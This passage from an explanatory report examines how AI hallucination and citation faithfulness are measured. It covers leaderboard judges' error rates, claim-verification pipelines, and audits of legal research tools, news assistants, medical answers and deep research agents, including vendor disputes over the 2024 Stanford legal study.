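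The two leaderboards also treat evasion differently. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. FACTS fails a response that is accurate but doesn't address the request. For example, if someone asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails. FACTS also fails any response with even one unsupported claim, so a score of around 70% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false.

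### How reliable are the graders?

Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade responses in FACTS Grounding. Each judges whether a response is fully supported, and the score averages their verdicts because models tend to favour their own answers. Google's researchers compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The published figures imply that people found 252 of these supported and 68 unsupported, and that the judges performed as follows.

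| Judge | Unsupported responses it caught | Supported responses it wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

Gemini agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that approved every response would have agreed 79% of the time without finding any errors.

If the judges rejected supported responses at these rates on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. Doroshenko lists GPT-5.2 as the leader in March 2026 with 76.2%, which might therefore be close to the maximum. This estimate is rough, because the judges' error rates may differ between models' responses. By the same arithmetic, a model whose every response was unsupported would score about 42%, yet o3 and o4-mini scored lower.

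Errors by a detector such as HHEM can also inflate a low hallucination rate. Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries contain an error, and that the detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 8% of the good ones. It would correctly flag 4% of all summaries and wrongly flag another 7.6%, for a reported rate of 11.6%. Such detectors, including an open version of HHEM, have scored below 80% accuracy on some tests. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, sold by the company that built it.

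To address the limits of existing detectors, Tamber, Bao and colleagues introduced FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. FaithJudge shows a language model human-annotated examples of hallucinations before the model grades a new response. The paper still concludes that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text they are given, even when that text is relevant. The evidence that these errors occur is therefore stronger than the evidence for any model's exact error rate.

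### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search mostly stops models from inventing sources, because they can copy a real URL from the results. It does much less to ensure that a source supports the claim it is cited for. On HalluHard's research questions, about half of the claims GPT-5.2 Thinking made with search were still not supported by the sources it cited.

A model can cite a source that doesn't support its claim for several reasons. It may have seen only a title and a short extract in the search results and filled in the rest from memory. It may have settled on the claim first and then found a page on the same topic. Or it may have overstated the source, for instance by saying that a drug works when the source shows only that it helped in one small trial. An unsupported citation is a faithfulness error but not always a factuality error, because the claim may still be true.

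Fan and colleagues built a grader to find these errors by reading the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. They found that, on tasks that need citations, models hallucinate more in the later turns of a conversation. They connect this with models conditioning on their own earlier output. An unsupported claim in the first answer becomes part of the model's input for the second.

The main remedy, for citations and summaries alike, is to verify the answer after the model has written it:

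1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, the software fetches the cited passage or searches for a new one.
3. A model judges whether the passage supports the claim.
4. The system removes, corrects or marks the claims that fail.

In the experiment by Obeso and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the good items. Suppose a checker with the same accuracy removed every claim it flagged from an answer with 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported. It would remove about 8 of the 10 unsupported claims and about 14 of the 90 supported ones, reducing the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 2.5%. Marking the flagged claims for a person to check would avoid losing the supported ones, but most of the marks would be false alarms.

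Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors caused by lost context. Two sentences may each match their source while their order implies a cause that neither source mentions. A false claim copied from a source will pass any check that compares the answer only with its sources.

### Questions that need several documents

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. If a question takes four steps and a model completes each correctly 95% of the time, it gets all four right only 81% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Searching several times, as agents do, makes it easier to find all the facts.

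Even when the prompt contains all the facts needed to answer a question, a model may fail to combine them. On MuSiQue questions with sufficient documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83.4% correctly and Gemma 23.3%. Joren and colleagues found that some of the errors came from failing to connect the facts or from faulty arithmetic, but they often couldn't identify the cause. Gemma did better on HotpotQA, with 64.1%, which they attribute to the shorter text it received.

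The search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes 268 questions that a model can answer only by combining several Wikipedia articles. The researchers used Gemini to write them from groups of related articles, then discarded any that Gemini could answer with ordinary web search. The published scores don't separate these from the other search questions, most of which also take more than one step. The best score on the whole search test rose from 83.8% in December 2025 to 85.6% in March 2026, when the leader was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Doroshenko.

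Google's remedy is to check repeatedly whether the retrieved passages are sufficient and to search again for whatever is missing. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, illustrate it with a question asking which of the two most watched finales of American television series was longer, and by how much. The first search identifies *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but not the finales' running times. A checking component compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, and flags the missing running times. Another component writes a new query, and the search continues until the checker finds nothing missing. The system then answers that the *M\*A\*S\*H* finale was longer by 52 minutes.

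On 824 questions of this kind, the system answered 90.1% correctly, even when it first had to choose the right collection of documents from four. The company reports accuracy up to 34% higher than standard retrieval on factual datasets. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the remaining 9.9% were false answers rather than admissions that the search had failed.

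More searching also can't find information that nobody recorded. In another of Google's examples, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions during a hospital stay. The first search finds nothing about allergies, but a second finds the missing notes. If there were no such notes, the system could not tell whether the patient had no reaction or the staff didn't record one, and the only safe answer would be that the records don't mention one.

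## How reliable are deployed tools that search before they answer?

Independent audits have found faults in a large share of answers from tools that search before answering. In 2024, three legal research tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. In 2025, 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant fault. These percentages describe older versions of the products, but court cases from 2026 show similar mistakes in newer ones.

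### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Companies that sell legal databases adopted retrieval early. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and compared them with GPT-4 without retrieval.

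They registered their 202 questions in March 2024, before running the test, so they couldn't choose questions that they had seen the tools fail. The set had four parts:

- 80 general questions about legal research, some of them from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as whether employers in one group of American states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult
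- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels

Legally trained graders marked the answers by hand. They first judged whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether its citations supported it. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. An additional grader checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original result on 85.4%.

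The last column of the table follows from the others. It leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall hallucination rate only because it gave few complete answers. It searches guides written by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for error.

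GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, while the tools were free to decline. An earlier study they cite found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions.

### Real cases, wrong law

Many of the errors involved real sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real opinion by another judge. The search probably matched the name to the plaintiff in that case, William Luther. In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. Westlaw attributed a promise made by the company behind the game *Second Life* to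 the court hearing a case against the company.

The tools failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 61% of Westlaw's, often after Westlaw had retrieved relevant documents. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more.

Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases it has flagged as overruled. If so, it hides the sources of the claims most likely to be false.

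The tools did better on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the premise, and Ask Practical Law AI usually declined to answer. But Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the researchers, describes a tool that agreed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell* and attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. She was in the majority, and the case did not involve copyright.

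### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study tested only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't intended for research into cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that. LawNext (2024) added that the study had quoted the claim about "nearly zero" hallucinations without mentioning that the claim referred to the Westlaw product, which the study hadn't tested.

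Magesh and colleagues replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. The company granted access after the first version of the study appeared, and the recommended tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

Thomson Reuters then cited its own tests, which it said showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were deliberately difficult and don't measure the error rate in everyday use. The two results could both be right, but only the vendors know what customers ask. LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the vendors relied on unpublished internal data, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

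Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) for the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. That narrow meaning makes it easier to advertise a tool as free of hallucination. The answer about Judge Wilgarten, for example, would not count as a hallucination because the case exists.

### Later evidence from legal work

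The main later test is *VLAIR* (2025), in which the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. An answer counted as accurate if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements. Alexi reports that its product was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%. According to LawNext (2025), the four products' overall scores were within four points of one another, so the specialised products had little advantage over ChatGPT.

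The lawyers' score shows that research without AI also produces errors. The questions and grading differ from those in the 2024 study, so the two sets of scores don't show how much legal tools have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will make the products look better than they are.

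The recent evidence on the leading products consists of individual cases. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled on errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a newer product than those in the 2024 study. LLRX reports that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that using real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, who had left the checking to his staff. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

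A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had similar experiences with the AI tools of both Westlaw and LexisNexis. If asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that does not say what the answer claims. These reports show that misgrounded answers still occur, but they don't measure how often.

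### What court records can and cannot measure

The best-known count of invented citations is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December. By 10 October 2026, it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor.

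The number of cases also depends on how many people use AI in court, how often opponents and judges check citations, and whether judges mention the problem in their decisions, so this growth doesn't mean that AI tools have become less accurate. AI use is now widespread. Stanford HAI lists research that found signs of it in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases.

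The database also doesn't measure how well retrieval works, because most records don't show whether the tool searched before it answered. A chatbot answering from memory may have invented the case, or a search tool may have misreported a real one. Invented references in published research papers show that nobody checked them, but they usually can't show how the tool produced them either.

Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

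### AI assistants and the news

The largest audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), came from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Twenty-two public media organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and professional journalists assessed the answers.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

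At least 25% of all the answers had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Many of that 25% probably had missing or misleading attributions, which make a claim harder to check but don't make it wrong. The sourcing and accuracy figures add up to more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of problem.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. A toolkit the EBU and BBC published with the study lists typical sourcing faults, such as inventing links and crediting a story to the wrong outlet.

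The BBC ran a smaller study earlier in 2025. The EBU and BBC report improvements since then but warn that the results from all 22 organisations are not directly comparable with the first study's. No one appears to have published a repeat with the assistants of 2026.

### Medical answers and their sources

The SourceCheckup audit tested whether the sources cited by language models supported the medical statements in their answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model used retrieval. In the HalluHard tests, which covered models rather than medical products, roughly 30% to 50% of medical claims still failed with search.

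Studies of invented medical references often test models without retrieval. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, for example, tested chatbots this way on ten topics in neurocritical care, all chosen by one specialist. Such studies can show how well a model remembers the literature, but not how reliable it is when it can look up papers.

### Reports by research agents

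A deep research agent searches the web many times and writes a report with citations. DeepResearch Bench has 100 PhD-level tasks and checks whether each cited page supports the claim beside it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of citations that passed ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Even at 94%, a report with 20 citations would contain about one that fails.

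The results were worse on DRACO, a test based on 100 requests from real users of the search engine Perplexity. The weakest areas were citations, where the best system scored 65%, and factual accuracy, where it scored 68%. The marking scheme deducts points for errors, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 35% of the citations were wrong.

Checking only the citations can also make a report look better than it is. Suppose a report makes 100 factual claims and cites a source for 50 of them. If 45 of those sources support their claims, citation accuracy is 90%, but citation recall, the share of all claims that a cited source supports, is only 45%.

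Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found poor citation recall in current systems and traced where the errors began. These systems use several agents, directed by one called the orchestrator. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as attaching the wrong source. Many of the errors therefore arose after the search, when the system combined its agents' findings. Two simple changes raised citation recall by 5%.

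*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* notes that benchmarks for research agents don't check whether cited web addresses exist. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the supporting passage and also assesses the source's reliability.

### Why the rates differ, and how quickly they age

The most consistent fault across these audits is citing a source that doesn't support the claim. The rates vary mainly because the audits count different things.

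| Products | What the audit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal research tools, 2024 | Answers with a false statement or a citation that doesn't support the claim | 17% to 33% |
| Four news assistants, 2025 | Answers with any significant problem | 45% |
| Four news assistants, 2025 | Answers with a major inaccuracy | 20% |
| Research agents on DeepResearch Bench | Citations that don't support the claim | 6% to 22% |

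The legal and news audits report fault rates per answer, which are usually higher than fault rates per claim. If each answer made ten claims, a 4% fault rate per claim would be enough to produce roughly Westlaw's rate. Harder questions also raise the rate, and refusals lower it. These audits therefore don't show whether legal tools are more reliable than news assistants.

Results can go out of date in about a year. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) finished testing LexisNexis's tool in April 2024, the same month the company released a new version. When a journal published their study, *Hallucination-Free?*, a year later, LexisNexis had already launched another product, Protégé. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel four months after publication. In the journal version, the researchers kept half the questions and answers private for future tests, in case models memorise the published half.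 They also warn that a vendor may fix the particular errors they reported without fixing the underlying problem.

### What a user can check

Opening a link shows only that the source exists. The user also has to find the relevant passage, compare any quotation word for word and check that the source supports the claim as strongly as it is stated. In a court decision, the passage may report one side's argument rather than the court's ruling. Claims without a citation need at least as much attention, as Westlaw's use of overruled cases shows.

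A source can support a claim and still not apply to the user's situation. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the type of court. A medical user would similarly need to check that a study is recent and that its patients resemble the person seeking treatment.

This checking can use up the time that the tool saves. Stanford HAI reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half and found the efficiency gains hard to measure because the answers took so much work to verify. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, which would make errors quicker to find. But links can't reveal a decision or study that the search missed, so the user has to run a separate search when an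 omission would matter.
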